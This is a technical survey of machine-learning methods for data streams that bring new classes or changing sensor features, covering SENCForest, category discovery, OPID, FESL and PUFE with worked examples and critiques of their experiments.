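A detector can report that some trees have an unfamiliar disease, but the monitor still has to learn to recognise that disease while the sensors keep sending readings. Most methods for this task repeat one cycle. The model either assigns an incoming instance to a known class or flags it as new. Flagged instances go into a small temporary store called a buffer. When the buffer is full, the system assigns its contents a new class label, updates the model so that the disease becomes a known class, and empties the buffer.

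*Classification under Streaming Emerging New Classes* (Mu, Ting and Zhou, 2016) defines a strict version of the task in which the model receives no true labels after the initial training data. The model must also meet the usual demands of a stream without storing any data permanently. The paper's method, SENCForest, uses one set of random decision trees to detect new classes, classify data and update the model.

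### Isolating unusual instances with random trees

SENCForest extends isolation forest, an anomaly detector that Fei Tony Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2008. Each tree starts from a random subsample of the training data, 200 instances in the SENCForest experiments. The algorithm does not use the class labels. It picks a random feature and a random cut-point between that feature's smallest and largest values, then splits the instances at the cut. It repeats this on each part until the parts are very small. These final parts are the tree's leaves, and each covers a box-shaped region of the feature space.

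Unusual instances tend to reach a leaf after few splits. Suppose 199 trees in the forest have a sap flow between 4 and 6 litres an hour and one has a flow of 1. A random cut between 1 and 6 has a 60 percent chance of landing between 1 and 4, which isolates the odd tree immediately. It has only a 4 percent chance of separating two trees with flows of 4.9 and 5.1. An instance's path length is the number of splits it goes through to reach a leaf, and a short path indicates an anomaly.

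SENCForest uses a threshold on path length to divide the leaves of each tree into normal and anomalous regions. It sorts the path lengths of all the leaves, considers every way of cutting the list into a short part $L^l$ and a long part $L^r$, and chooses

$$\hat{\tau}=\arg\min_{\tau}\,\big|\sigma(L^r)-\sigma(L^l)\big|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For path lengths of 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 11, the best cut is between 4 and 9, because both parts then have the same spread. The rule needs no tuning. However, it always finds a cut, so it marks some regions as anomalous even when the training data contain nothing odd.

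A short path alone cannot distinguish a new disease from a tree with rust in a drought. SENCForest therefore draws a ball inside each anomalous region. Its centre $c$ is the average of the region's training instances, and its radius $r$ is the distance from $c$ to the farthest of them. An instance inside the ball counts as an outlier of a known class, and one outside it counts as new. If the training instances in a region have sap flows of 1, 1.5 and 2, the centre is 1.5 and the radius is 0.5. An instance with a flow of 1.8 then counts as a known class, and one with a flow of 0.3 counts as new.

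The ball relies on Zhou's assumption that new-class instances are more abnormal than the outliers of known classes, so it fails when that assumption is false. For example, a new disease whose readings fall in a normal region gets a known label. A region with only one training instance has a ball of radius zero, so nearly every later instance that lands there counts as new. Combining 100 trees reduces the effect of such regions.

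To turn the detector into a classifier, SENCForest records how many training instances of each class fell into each leaf. An instance in a normal region or inside a ball gets the most frequent class in its leaf. The forest outputs the most common answer among its trees, which can be "new". The system can then delete the training data, because the leaves hold the class counts, centres and radii that it needs.

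### From a full buffer to a new class

The buffer in the main experiments has 250 places. How fast it fills, and with what, depends on how common the new class is. Suppose a third of the stream is new, the detector catches 80 percent of the new instances, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of the known ones. Out of every 100 instances, about 26.7 new and 3.3 known ones enter the buffer. It is full after about 833 instances, and 11 percent of its contents will get the wrong label. The same detector does much worse when the new class is rare:

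| New instances in the stream | Instances until the buffer is full | Known instances in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 833 | 11% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 36% |
| 1% | 4,348 | 86% |
| 0% | 5,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the system adds a class that does not correspond to any real one. SENCForest updates whenever the buffer is full, without checking whether the contents belong together. A forest service would want somebody to inspect a few of the flagged trees before the model updates.

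The update gives every instance in the buffer the same new label and sends a random sample of them down each tree. SENCForest replaces each leaf they reach with a new subtree. Growing the subtree properly would require the old training instances, which no longer exist, so SENCForest substitutes pseudo-instances, which are copies of the leaf's centre with the recorded labels. If a leaf has recorded three instances labelled "rusty" and one labelled "healthy", and 20 buffered instances reach it, the subtree grows from 24 points. The four pseudo-instances have the same position, so no cut can separate them and they stay together in one leaf.

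Mu and colleagues conclude that an update does not change predictions for known classes, but this is certain only at the centre of the old leaf. The real rusty trees were scattered around that centre, and a similar tree near the leaf's edge may now fall in a part of the subtree that belongs to the new class.

Memory stays limited because a forest stops growing when it reaches a set number of classes, three in the experiments. The system then starts another forest for later classes. With several forests, an instance counts as new only if all of them output "new". Otherwise it gets the known class output by the largest share of trees. The system deletes a forest that has not output any of its known classes for a long time, or the least used forest if the number of forests reaches its limit first. A disease that returned years after the system deleted its forest would count as new again.

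### How SENCForest performed

Mu and colleagues simulated streams from five datasets: artificial two-dimensional points, network connections, forest plots, smartphone signals from six human activities, and the MNIST digits. Every stream started with two known classes. For the four real datasets, the model trained on 500 labelled instances of each known class. A third class appeared during the first 1,000 instances of the stream and a fourth during the next 1,500, with all classes equally frequent. They averaged the results of ten trials per dataset.

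SENCForest received no labels after the start, whereas the methods it was compared with received much more information. Those that retrained from a buffer received the true labels of everything in it. LACU-SVM, which like EULAC learns from unlabelled data, also received an extra unlabelled set. ECSMiner, which M. M. Masud and colleagues published in 2011, received true labels at fixed intervals.

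SENCForest still had the highest F1 for detecting new instances on all five datasets, though its leads over LACU-SVM on MNIST and over ECSMiner on the forest-plot data were not significant. It tied for the highest overall accuracy with a variant that used SENCForest only for detection and a separate classifier for the known classes. LACU-SVM was not significantly worse in accuracy on MNIST or the artificial data, and neither was a one-versus-rest classifier on the artificial data. Ordinary isolation forest was worse at detecting new classes on every dataset, significantly on four, which suggests that the balls are useful.

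The comparison has some weaknesses. Mu and colleagues wrote their own version of ECSMiner, and it did poorly on the three datasets that its inventors had not used. They also suspect that two other detectors would have done better if they had tried more settings. More importantly, the new class made up a third or a quarter of the stream, which is close to the most favourable row of the table above.

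A longer test on MNIST introduced twelve new classes in succession. Each period had 1,000 instances from one new class and two known ones. SENCForest kept its accuracy without labels and did better when it received the true labels of half or all of the buffer. ECSMiner and LACU-SVM became less accurate as the stream went on, even with labels, and LACU-SVM took longer and longer to train. But MNIST has only ten digits, and the test used two initial and twelve new classes, so at least four of the "new" classes were digits that had appeared before. The test therefore favoured models that had deleted an old class, and it does not show the harm done by deleting a class that the model should still recognise.

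SENCForest also assumes that only one new class appears per period, so two diseases that arrive together become one class. In a test with two new classes per period, it performed about as well as before, but only because the scoring also treated them as one. Mu and colleagues suggest clustering the buffer before the update if the classes need to be told apart. They left concept drift to future work. A monitor trained in summer could flag healthy trees in winter, fill its buffer with them and learn them as a new disease.

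### Other designs for streams

According to Mu and colleagues, ECSMiner groups the training data into clusters and buffers the instances that fall outside all of them. It then applies a further measure to decide whether these instances form a new class, a check that SENCForest lacks. ECSMiner can update only if the true labels arrive within a fixed time. This would suit a forest service that sends someone to examine suspicious trees every week, but labels for a monitor in a remote area might take months to arrive.

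*Semi-Supervised Streaming Learning with Emerging New Labels* (Zhu and Li, 2020) covers streams in which only a few instances have labels. Its method, SEEN, uses random trees to detect new classes and spreads the available labels to similar unlabelled instances. It can therefore use labels from occasional field visits without requiring a visit to every flagged tree.

Clusters can also supply the score for detection. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience to the Flowing Unknown*, give an instance $x$ a share in each of $M$ clusters according to its distance $d_m$ from the cluster's centre:

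$$p_m=\frac{1/d_m^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}1/d_j^2},\qquad H(x)=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\log_M p_m.$$

The entropy $H(x)$ is high when the shares are nearly equal. With two clusters, an instance at distances 1 and 3 has an entropy of 0.47, while one at distances 10 and 12 has an entropy of 0.98 and so counts as unknown. But an instance exactly halfway between two known clusters has an entropy of 1, even if it is close to both. High entropy can therefore indicate either a new class or doubt about which known class an instance belongs to.

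Barcina-Blanco and colleagues found that this framework detected more unknown instances than classifiers without it but did worse on known classes. On the harder artificial datasets, with a tenth of the classes missing from training, its F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary classifier. Their design includes a step that turns buffered instances into a new class, but they left it out of the experiments and instead gave the models true labels immediately after each prediction. They note that drift can affect the omitted step.

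Speed is a separate problem for data with many features, such as texts described by their word counts, because comparing each new text with many stored ones takes too long. A matrix sketch is a much smaller matrix that preserves the main directions of variation in a large one. For example, 100,000 texts described by 10,000 words fill a matrix with a billion entries, whereas a sketch with 100 rows has a million. *Streaming Classification with Emerging New Class by Class Matrix Sketching* (Mu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) maintains two such sketches to detect new classes, classify known ones and update the model. It reports faster updates than earlier methods, with comparable accuracy.

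### Neural networks that learn classes in turn

SENCForest can add a class by changing only the leaves that buffered instances reach. In a neural network, all classes share most of the weights, so learning a new class can cause catastrophic forgetting of earlier ones. Class-incremental learning is the study of how to add classes one after another without this forgetting.

*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) reviews the main ways to keep a model from forgetting old classes. Some methods, such as elastic weight consolidation, limit changes to the weights most important for old classes. Replay methods store a few old examples and mix them with the new data. A random sample of 1,000 instances from the whole stream would contain only about ten from a class that makes up one percent of it. Storing an equal number of examples from each class protects rare classes. Another rule keeps the examples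 closest to the average of their class. Even so, if an old class has 20 stored examples and a new one has 500, the network tends to favour the new class.

A third remedy is distillation, which trains the new network to reproduce the outputs of the old one. Let $q_k(x)$ be the old network's probability for class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ the new network's. A common form of the loss for an example with label $y$ is

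$$L=-\log p_y(x)-\lambda\sum_{k\in\text{old}}q_k(x)\log p_k(x).$$

The first term rewards the correct label. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the new network's predictions for the old classes close to the old network's. It needs no labels because the old network supplies $q_k(x)$.

OpenCML combines these remedies with the full cycle for short texts, such as requests to a chatbot. The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each known class and rejects a text when every output is below its threshold. A clustering algorithm groups the rejected texts, and a keyword extractor names each group. The network then learns these groups as new classes, using distillation and stored examples. Over four rounds, the highest average accuracy was 82.54 percent and the lowest accuracy was 65.87 percent. Distillation protects previously learned classes, but it cannot correct a bad cluster. If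 the clustering algorithm groups questions about cafés with questions about concerts, the network learns them as one class.

### Discovering classes in unlabelled data

Category discovery focuses on this grouping step. The survey *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) defines the task as using labelled data from known classes to sort unlabelled data into classes, including new ones. Researchers initially assumed that all the unlabelled instances belonged to new classes. Since 2022, most research has been on generalized category discovery, in which the unlabelled data contain both known and new classes.

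The first method for this task, also called GCD, starts from a pretrained image network. It trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and to labelled images of the same class. It then runs k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres and recomputes the centres until they stop changing, but it keeps labelled images in the clusters of their own classes. Later methods often replace the clustering with a trainable classifier that has one output for each known and each new class.

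The clusters have no names, so researchers match them to the true classes before scoring. If instance $i$ of $n$ unlabelled ones belongs to class $y_i$ and the method puts it in cluster $c_i$, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\big|\{i:\pi(c_i)=y_i\}\big|,$$

the share of instances that the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ of clusters to classes gets right. He and colleagues collected results for many methods on two pretrained networks, DINO and its successor DINOv2. The table gives accuracy on new classes, in percent, for three collections of photographs with many similar classes.

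| Photographs | GCD (2022), DINO | Best method, DINO | GCD (2022), DINOv2 | Best method, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 48.7 | 82.4 | 72.3 | 93.4 |
| Cars | 29.9 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 79.2 |
| Aircraft | 46.9 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 84.1 |

Progress has been fast, but much of it comes from better features. On the car dataset, replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised the 2022 method's score by 34.8 points, almost as much as switching to the best newer method while keeping DINO.

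The matching also makes some published figures too high. If a classifier has an output trained to mean rust, the matching may still reassign that output to a new disease if that raises the score. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one known and one new class. The classifier gets 12 of 102 instances right, labels 46 new instances as known and labels 44 known ones as new. When the matching swaps the meanings of the two outputs, 90 instances count as correct.

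Wang and colleagues propose scoring models by keeping the meanings of the known outputs fixed and matching only the new outputs to classes. They rescored seven combinations of method and pretrained network this way. Scores on CIFAR-10 did not change, and new-class accuracy on the bird dataset fell by at most two points. On a collection of herbarium specimens with 683 classes, it fell by between 17 and 26 points, and the best result was only 18.5 percent. The bird figures in the table are therefore probably about right, but the methods still do poorly at sorting hundreds of similar plant species.

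The standard setting also assumes two things that a forest monitor would lack: a large unlabelled dataset, available all at once, and the number of classes. Most studies even measure accuracy on the unlabelled data used in training. Wang and colleagues, following common practice, take the number of classes as given by default. Researchers can estimate it, for example by running k-means with different values of $k$ and keeping the one that best recovers the labelled classes. This works if the new classes are about as distinct from each other as the known ones, but He and colleagues still count estimating the number among the field's main unsolved problems.

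In *OmniGCD*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2026) trained one model on artificial data and applied it to 16 datasets of images, texts, sounds and aerial or satellite data without further training. The model rearranges an encoder's features so that k-means can separate the classes more easily. Average accuracy was 17.9 points above the baselines for text but only 1.5 points above them for audio. The method still needs the complete unlabelled set, because it compresses all the features together before rearranging them. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) extends the task to video and also defines it over a large unlabelled dataset.

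Continual category discovery divides the unlabelled data into a sequence of batches. Each batch may contain new classes, so these methods must also avoid forgetting earlier ones. Some store an average feature vector for each class, and others use distillation. A forest service could run such a method once a month, but the monitor could not identify a new disease between runs.

### Discovering classes one instance at a time

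On-the-fly category discovery removes the batch. The model trains on labelled instances of known classes and then has to assign each arriving instance immediately, either to an existing class or to a newly created one. Most methods create a class when no existing one is close enough. Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, instead compare the evidence for both options. If $z$ holds the features of the new instance and $n_k$ is the number of instances in class $k$ so far, the scores are

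$$\text{existing class }k:\ n_k\,p(z\mid k),\qquad \text{new class}:\ \alpha\,p(z\mid\text{new}),$$

and the highest score wins. The density $p(z\mid k)$ describes where the instances of class $k$ lie. The density $p(z\mid\text{new})$ describes where an as yet unseen class might produce an instance, and the method estimates it from the typical width of the known classes and the distances between them. The constant $\alpha$ sets how readily the model creates classes. Gu and colleagues use $10^{-9}$, so $z$ must be more than 50 billion times as probable under "new" as under a class with 50 members. With 768 features, such ratios are possible because small differences in each feature multiply.

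A class created from one instance starts with the average shape of the known classes, and its density becomes sharper with each further member. Without these updates, accuracy on new bird species fell from 51.6 to 27.0 percent, the same as the earlier method PHE. Storing the shapes of 200 bird classes takes 619 megabytes. Compressing them with a matrix sketch reduces this to 51 megabytes and lowers overall accuracy by about one point.

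Gu and colleagues do not give their model the number of classes. It produced 175 classes for 200 bird species and 177 for 196 types of car, while PHE produced 318 and 709. Even with a nearly correct number of classes, their model was only 19.7 percent accurate on the new types of car. These scores also rely on matching all classes at once, which Wang and colleagues criticise.

On some data, methods that work without a batch are much less accurate than batch methods. On ImageNet-100, a collection of 100 varied classes, DP-BOA's accuracy on new classes was 12.7 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for SimGCD, a standard batch method that starts from the same kind of pretrained network. SimGCD can compare all the unlabelled images before it determines the classes, whereas DP-BOA cannot correct an early decision.

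DP-BOA also keeps its feature network fixed after training. *TALON* (2026) describes a method that updates both the network and its stored class representations from incoming unlabelled instances. This could help the features adapt to the new classes. But the updates rely on the model's own predictions, so a wrong assignment can affect the features the model uses for every class.

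## Carrying a model over when features vanish and appear

A new disease adds a class for a forest-monitoring model to predict but leaves its input features unchanged. When new sensors replace failed ones, the features change, and the model's learned weights no longer match its inputs. The old model can still help if some features remain, or if the old and new sensors both collect data for a short period.

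### Why the old weights do not fit

Suppose the monitor computes a disease score $x_1+x_2$ from two sensors that nearly always give the same reading, and the second one fails. Deleting its term leaves $x_1$, about half the right score, so the best model for the remaining sensor is $2x_1$. Losing one feature can therefore change the best weights for all the others. The old weight may also be wrong for a replacement sensor, which could be in a different place or report volts instead of degrees.

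Zhou argues that in most cases old experience is useless when the old and new data share neither features nor instances. Suppose the old model learned that warm trunks indicate disease, and the new sensors report a voltage. The voltage might rise or fall with temperature, and the old data don't show which, so the old model can't be used to judge a tree with a high voltage. Labels for the new readings would help, but the monitor would then be learning from those labels, as a new model would. The sensor's data sheet could also show how voltage relates to temperature, which may be why Zhou writes "most cases". Streams without shared data or this kind of outside knowledge need other methods.

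### Passing information to the surviving features

*One-Pass Learning with Incremental and Decremental Features* (Hou and Zhou, 2016) proposes OPID, a method for the case in which some features survive. OPID learns in two stages. In the first, all the old features are still available, and OPID prepares for the loss by training a second model on only the features that will survive. In the second, some old features have vanished, new ones have appeared, and only one small batch of labelled data is available.

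Let $x_i$ be the full list of old features for instance $i$, $x_i^s$ its surviving part, and $y_i$ the label, coded as a number. The first stage finds weights $w$ for the full model and $w^s$ for the surviving-feature model by minimising

$$\sum_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle-y_i)^2+\sum_i(\langle w^s,x_i^s\rangle-y_i)^2+\lambda\sum_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle-\langle w^s,x_i^s\rangle)^2+\rho\,(\|w\|^2+\|w^s\|^2),$$

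where $\langle w,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the features. The first term is the full model's squared error, and the second is the surviving-feature model's. The third penalises disagreement between their predictions, with $\lambda$ setting how much agreement matters. The last term keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, with strength $\rho$. If the label is 1, the full model predicts 0.9 and the smaller model 0.5, the first three terms are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.16 for $\lambda=1$.

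Hou and Zhou describe the first stage as compressing important information from the vanishing features into the surviving ones, but the formula supports this less well than it seems to. When $\rho=0$, $w^s$ makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary least squares on the surviving features alone, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Least squares splits the labels into a part that the surviving features can fit and a remainder that no weighting of them can fit. The full model can use the vanishing features to fit some of the remainder, but the smaller model cannot, and the agreement term only pulls the full model towards the smaller one. When $\rho>0$, the vanishing features influence $w^s$, but $\rho$ stays fixed while the other terms grow with every instance, so the influence fades as data accumulate. This analysis is specific to linear models with squared loss.

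Squared loss has the advantage of making one-pass learning exact. The best weights solve a linear system whose coefficients are running sums:

$$\begin{pmatrix}(1+\lambda)\sum x_ix_i^\top+\rho I & -\lambda\sum x_i(x_i^s)^\top\\ -\lambda\sum x_i^sx_i^\top & (1+\lambda)\sum x_i^s(x_i^s)^\top+\rho I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w\\ w^s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sum x_iy_i\\ \sum x_i^sy_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

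The system adds each instance's products to the sums and can then discard the instance. The result is the same as if the system had stored every instance.

With $d_v$ vanishing and $d_s$ surviving features, the large matrix has $(d_v+2d_s)^2$ entries. For a dataset of vehicle sensor signals with 25 vanishing and 50 surviving features, the matrix has 15,625 entries, while the 48,000 original instances contain 3.6 million numbers. The matrix no longer saves space when there are many features. On Gisette, a handwritten-digit dataset with thousands of features, it has 38 million entries, while the 6,000 instances contain only 22 million numbers. Hou and Zhou also show how to update the inverse of the matrix directly. Updating it one instance at a time requires inverting only a 3-by-3 matrix, but the large inverse still has to fit in memory.

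### Combining old predictions with new features

In the second stage, OPID feeds the surviving features to $w^s$ and treats the resulting scores, $q$, as new features. There is one score per class. One classifier uses only $q$, and another uses $q$ together with the newly arrived features $x^{\text{new}}$. In the main version, the output is

$$\hat y=\sqrt{a_1}\,\langle v,q\rangle+\sqrt{a_2}\,\langle\bar v,[q,x^{\text{new}}]\rangle,\qquad a_1+a_2=1.$$

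The algorithm alternately solves for the coefficients $v$ and $\bar v$ and updates the shares $a_1$ and $a_2$. A simpler version, OPIDe, trains the two classifiers separately and chooses the shares by cross-validation.

The scores help because they are few and draw on much more data than the second stage provides. The experiment on DNA sequences had 80 surviving features, 50 new ones and three classes. A new model would have to fit 130 weights per class from as few as 60 examples. OPID's larger classifier has 53 inputs, three of which are scores learned from 1,200 earlier examples. Training on $q$ instead of using it as the final answer also lets the new data correct the old model.

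Hou and Zhou tested both versions against a linear classifier that learned only from the second-stage data. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest second-stage training sets.

| Dataset | Fewest examples | New model | OPID | Most examples | New model | OPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0 or 5 | 40 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 320 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| DNA | 60 | 76.9 | 92.5 | 300 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
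| Splice | 40 | 66.3 | 80.3 | 320 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Vehicle sensors | 60 | 65.3 | 71.5 | 480 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| Gisette | 40 | 88.0 | 97.1 | 300 | 94.1 | 95.3 |

Across these datasets and a three-digit version of MNIST, with four training sizes each, both versions were significantly better than the new model in all 24 cases. The advantage shrinks as new data accumulate; on DNA, it fell from 15.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

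However, all the competing classifiers learned only from the small second-stage batch. The comparison omitted the obvious alternative, a model trained on the earlier data using only the surviving features and no agreement term. The gains therefore show that the earlier labelled data are valuable, but not that information from the vanished features helped.

Not all the datasets test the use of new features, either. On DNA and Splice, a classifier with only the new features did no better than guessing at the smallest training sizes. Almost all the useful information there came through the surviving features. Hou and Zhou also created the changes artificially, usually by treating the first quarter of the features as vanished and the last quarter as new. As the share of surviving features increased, accuracy rose on the vehicle data but fluctuated on Gisette.

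OPID handles one change of features, after which the surviving and new features have to stay. Hou and Zhou leave relaxing this requirement to later work. A forest service would also need to know which sensors were about to fail, because the system has to accumulate the sums for $w^s$ while those sensors still work. It could identify them by grouping sensors by battery age.

### Mapping new sensors to old ones

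Even if no old sensor survives, a forest service can install the replacements before the old batteries run out. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) introduced FESL, a method for this situation. The data has only the old features for a long period, then both old and new features for a short overlap of $B$ instances, and then only the new features.

During the overlap, FESL learns to reconstruct the old readings from the new ones. Let $x_i$ be the old features and $z_i$ the new features of the same instance. Least squares chooses the matrix $M$ that minimises $\sum_i\|x_i-M^\top z_i\|^2$, which gives

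$$M=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}z_iz_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}z_ix_i^\top\Big).$$

With one old and one new sensor, $M$ is a single number. If the new sensor reads 1, 2 and 3 while the old one reads 2, 4 and 5, then $M=25/14\approx1.79$. If the new sensor later reads 4, the reconstructed reading for the old sensor is about 7.1. Both sums can again accumulate one instance at a time.

After the overlap, the old model predicts from the reconstructions $M^\top z$. For a linear model, this is the same as giving the new features starting weights $Mw$, because $\langle w,M^\top z\rangle=\langle Mw,z\rangle$. A second model starts from scratch on the new features. When the true label arrives, online gradient descent moves both models' weights a small step in the direction that reduces the latest loss. The old model should do better at first, but the new one may overtake it later because it does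 not depend on the accuracy of the map $M$.

The inverse in the formula exists only if the overlap has at least as many instances as there are new features. Suppose the overlap has only one instance, in which two new sensors both read 1 and the old sensor reads 2. Doubling the first new reading, doubling the second, and adding the two all fit this instance perfectly. If the new sensors later read 3 and 1, these maps estimate the old sensor's reading as 6, 2 and 4, respectively.

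This problem affects FESL's own experiments. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* used overlaps of 5 or 10 instances for its synthetic data, 50 for news texts and 40 for radio signals, and most of these datasets had more new features than overlapping instances. The experiments must therefore have used some substitute for the printed inverse. The pseudoinverse is a standard choice. It picks the smallest weights that fit, so in the example it would add the two readings. But a map learned this way from five instances can pass on at most five independent combinations of the new features, and the old model can never use the rest.

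A map can be poor even when there are enough instances. A service with 30 new sensors and hourly readings would have 30 overlap instances after little more than a day. If the weather hardly changed that day, the readings would be nearly identical, and small measurement errors could have a large effect on the map. The relation between the sensors must also stay the same after the overlap. *Learning with Feature and Distribution Evolvable Streams* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) studies streams in which both the features and the distribution change.

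### Deciding which model to trust

FESL does not need to know when the new model will overtake the old one. One version, FESL-c, combines the two predictions with weights $\alpha_{1}$ and $\alpha_{2}$, which start at one half. After each round $t$, the weights shrink according to the losses $\ell_{i,t}$:

$$\alpha_{i,t+1}=\frac{\alpha_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}}{\alpha_{1,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{1,t}}+\alpha_{2,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{2,t}}}.$$

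The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. For $T=1{,}000$ rounds, the theoretically recommended value is about 0.074. With this value, if the old model has a loss of 0.2 per round and the new one 0.6, the old model's weight after 50 rounds is about 0.82.

If every loss lies between 0 and 1 and is a convex function of the prediction, FESL-c's cumulative loss satisfies

$$L_{\text{FESL-c}}\le\min(L_{\text{old}},L_{\text{new}})+\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln2}.$$

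The extra term is about 18.6 for 1,000 rounds, or less than 0.02 per round.

The proof follows the quantity $W_t=e^{-\eta L_{\text{old},t}}+e^{-\eta L_{\text{new},t}}$, where the exponents contain the losses up to round $t$. It starts at 2 and cannot end below $e^{-\eta\min(L_{\text{old}},L_{\text{new}})}$, because each of the two models contributes a positive amount. Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the weighted average of the two losses in round $t$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives

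$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\le-\eta\bar\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Adding up all rounds and rearranging yields

$$\sum_t\bar\ell_t\le\min(L_{\text{old}},L_{\text{new}})+\frac{\ln2}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Because the loss is convex, the combined prediction's loss is at most $\bar\ell_t$ in every round. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln2/T}$ minimizes the sum of the last two terms and gives the bound.

The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, whose $\eta^2/8$ term requires losses between 0 and 1. If losses could reach 25, the extra term would grow 25-fold, to 465 for 1,000 rounds, even with the best choice of $\eta$. With no upper limit, the loss from a single terrible prediction could exceed any bound. The squared and logistic losses that FESL uses have no upper limit, so the theorem applies only if they are kept in range, for example by restricting the weights and rescaling.

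Even with bounded losses, the theorem guarantees little if both models are poor. If each has a loss of 0.5 per round, FESL-c may have a total loss of up to 518.6 over 1,000 rounds. The guarantee is also weak over short periods, and a new model needs the most help in its first few rounds. For $T=10$, the extra term is 1.86, or almost 0.19 per round.

The other version, FESL-s, picks one model at random in each round, with probability equal to its weight. The update guarantees each model a small share of the total weight, so a model that has done badly can regain weight quickly. The bound for FESL-s compares its loss with that of the best single switch from the old model to the new one. Suppose the old model loses 0.1 per round for 500 rounds and 0.5 per round for the next 500, while the new one does the reverse. Each loses 300 in total, but switching at the right moment loses only 100. With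 the recommended settings, the bound for FESL-s adds about 68 to that 100, so its expected loss is at most about 168, whereas the bound for FESL-c is 318.6. When one model is better throughout, FESL-c has the stronger guarantee.

### How much the combination adds

*Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* tested FESL on 30 datasets, including standard classification data, Reuters news texts and one real dataset of signals from radio tags (RFID), in which new aerials replaced old ones tracking moving goods. Most of the others had a computer-generated second set of features.

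In *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution*, Hou, Zhang and Zhou (2019) later reran both versions on eight standard datasets and the RFID data. The table gives some of their results for a complete overlap period. The first four rows show accuracy in percent, and the last shows the mean squared error in locating the goods, where lower is better.

| Dataset | New model | Old model, frozen | Old model, updated | FESL-c | FESL-s |
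|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 77.3 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Credit-a | 68.8 | 64.6 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Diabetes | 61.4 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Splice | 56.6 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| RFID (error) | 2.175 | 1.641 | 1.297 | 1.309 | 1.309 |

Reusing the old model clearly helps, and so does updating it, but neither version of FESL beat the updated old model on any of the nine datasets. One NIPS reviewer of *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2017) noticed the same pattern in the original RFID results, and suggested that the map between features matters more than a clever way of combining predictions. Another considered the theory a direct extension of existing work on learning from expert advice. Both objections are fair. The weights are best understood as protection against a bad map, and few of the maps in these tests were bad.

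The synthetic tests also favoured FESL. Hou, Zhang and Zhou created the new features by multiplying the old ones by a random matrix, so the relation between the two sets was linear, as FESL assumes. A new humidity sensor may have no such relation to an old thermometer. The RFID test is more realistic, although the new aerials stood beside the old ones, which should make the map between them easier to learn. The average errors in the RFID test are above 1, so the theorem does not cover these losses unless they are rescaled.

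### When the old sensors fail one by one

FESL requires all the old sensors to keep working throughout the overlap. In a forest, some batteries would die earlier than others, leaving gaps in the old readings needed to learn the map. *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* introduced PUFE, which fills these gaps first.

PUFE assumes that the old readings depend on a small number $r$ of underlying patterns. If three sensors always read in the proportion 1:2:3, there is only one pattern. When the third sensor is dead and the others read 2 and 4, its reading should have been 6. In general, let $V$ be a matrix whose $r$ columns are the main patterns in the earlier complete data, which PUFE finds with a matrix sketch. For an instance with working sensors $\Omega$ and readings $m_\Omega$, the completed list is

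$$\hat m=V(V_\Omega^\top V_\Omega)^{-1}V_\Omega^\top m_\Omega,$$

where $V_\Omega$ contains the rows of $V$ for the working sensors. The formula finds the mixture of patterns that best fits the available readings and uses it to fill in the rest. PUFE then learns the map from new to old features as FESL does.

Hou and colleagues prove that completion is exact with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of working sensors is at least

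$$7\mu r\ln\frac{rb}{\delta},$$

where $b$ is the number of overlap instances. The value $\mu$ measures how unevenly the patterns are spread over sensors and instances, and its minimum is 1. The theorem assumes that sensors fail at random and that the earlier data contain exactly $r$ patterns, which the overlap data share. Even with $\mu=1$, two patterns, 40 overlap instances and $\delta=0.05$, it requires 104 working sensors. A small network could not meet this condition, although without noise two well-placed sensors would be enough to identify two patterns.

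On the RFID data, PUFE's error was 1.304 with a complete overlap, 1.724 with simulated gaps and 1.581 after completion, so completion removed about a third of the error that the gaps had added. On each of the eight classification datasets, completion raised PUFE's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage point, even where the gaps had lowered it by far more. On credit-a, for example, accuracy was 78.8 percent with a complete overlap, 72.1 with gaps and 72.2 after completion. Hou and colleagues attribute the cases without improvement to data with more than a few patterns. In kr-vs-kp, a set of chess positions, no feature is a combination of the others, so the working features cannot determine the missing ones.

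PUFE also replaces FESL's weights with a scheme that needs no $\eta$ and can combine any number of models. A model can "sleep" until its features appear, so the scheme can handle several generations of sensors without anyone choosing which models to include. This flexibility weakens the worst-case guarantee. With two models and 1,000 rounds, the bound on the extra loss can reach about 106, compared with 18.6 for FESL-c. PUFE's bound is smaller when the models' losses stay close to that of the combination. *One-pass online learning from data streams with unpredictable feature evolution* (Zhang, Yin and Zhou, 2026) is a later paper on gradual sensor loss.

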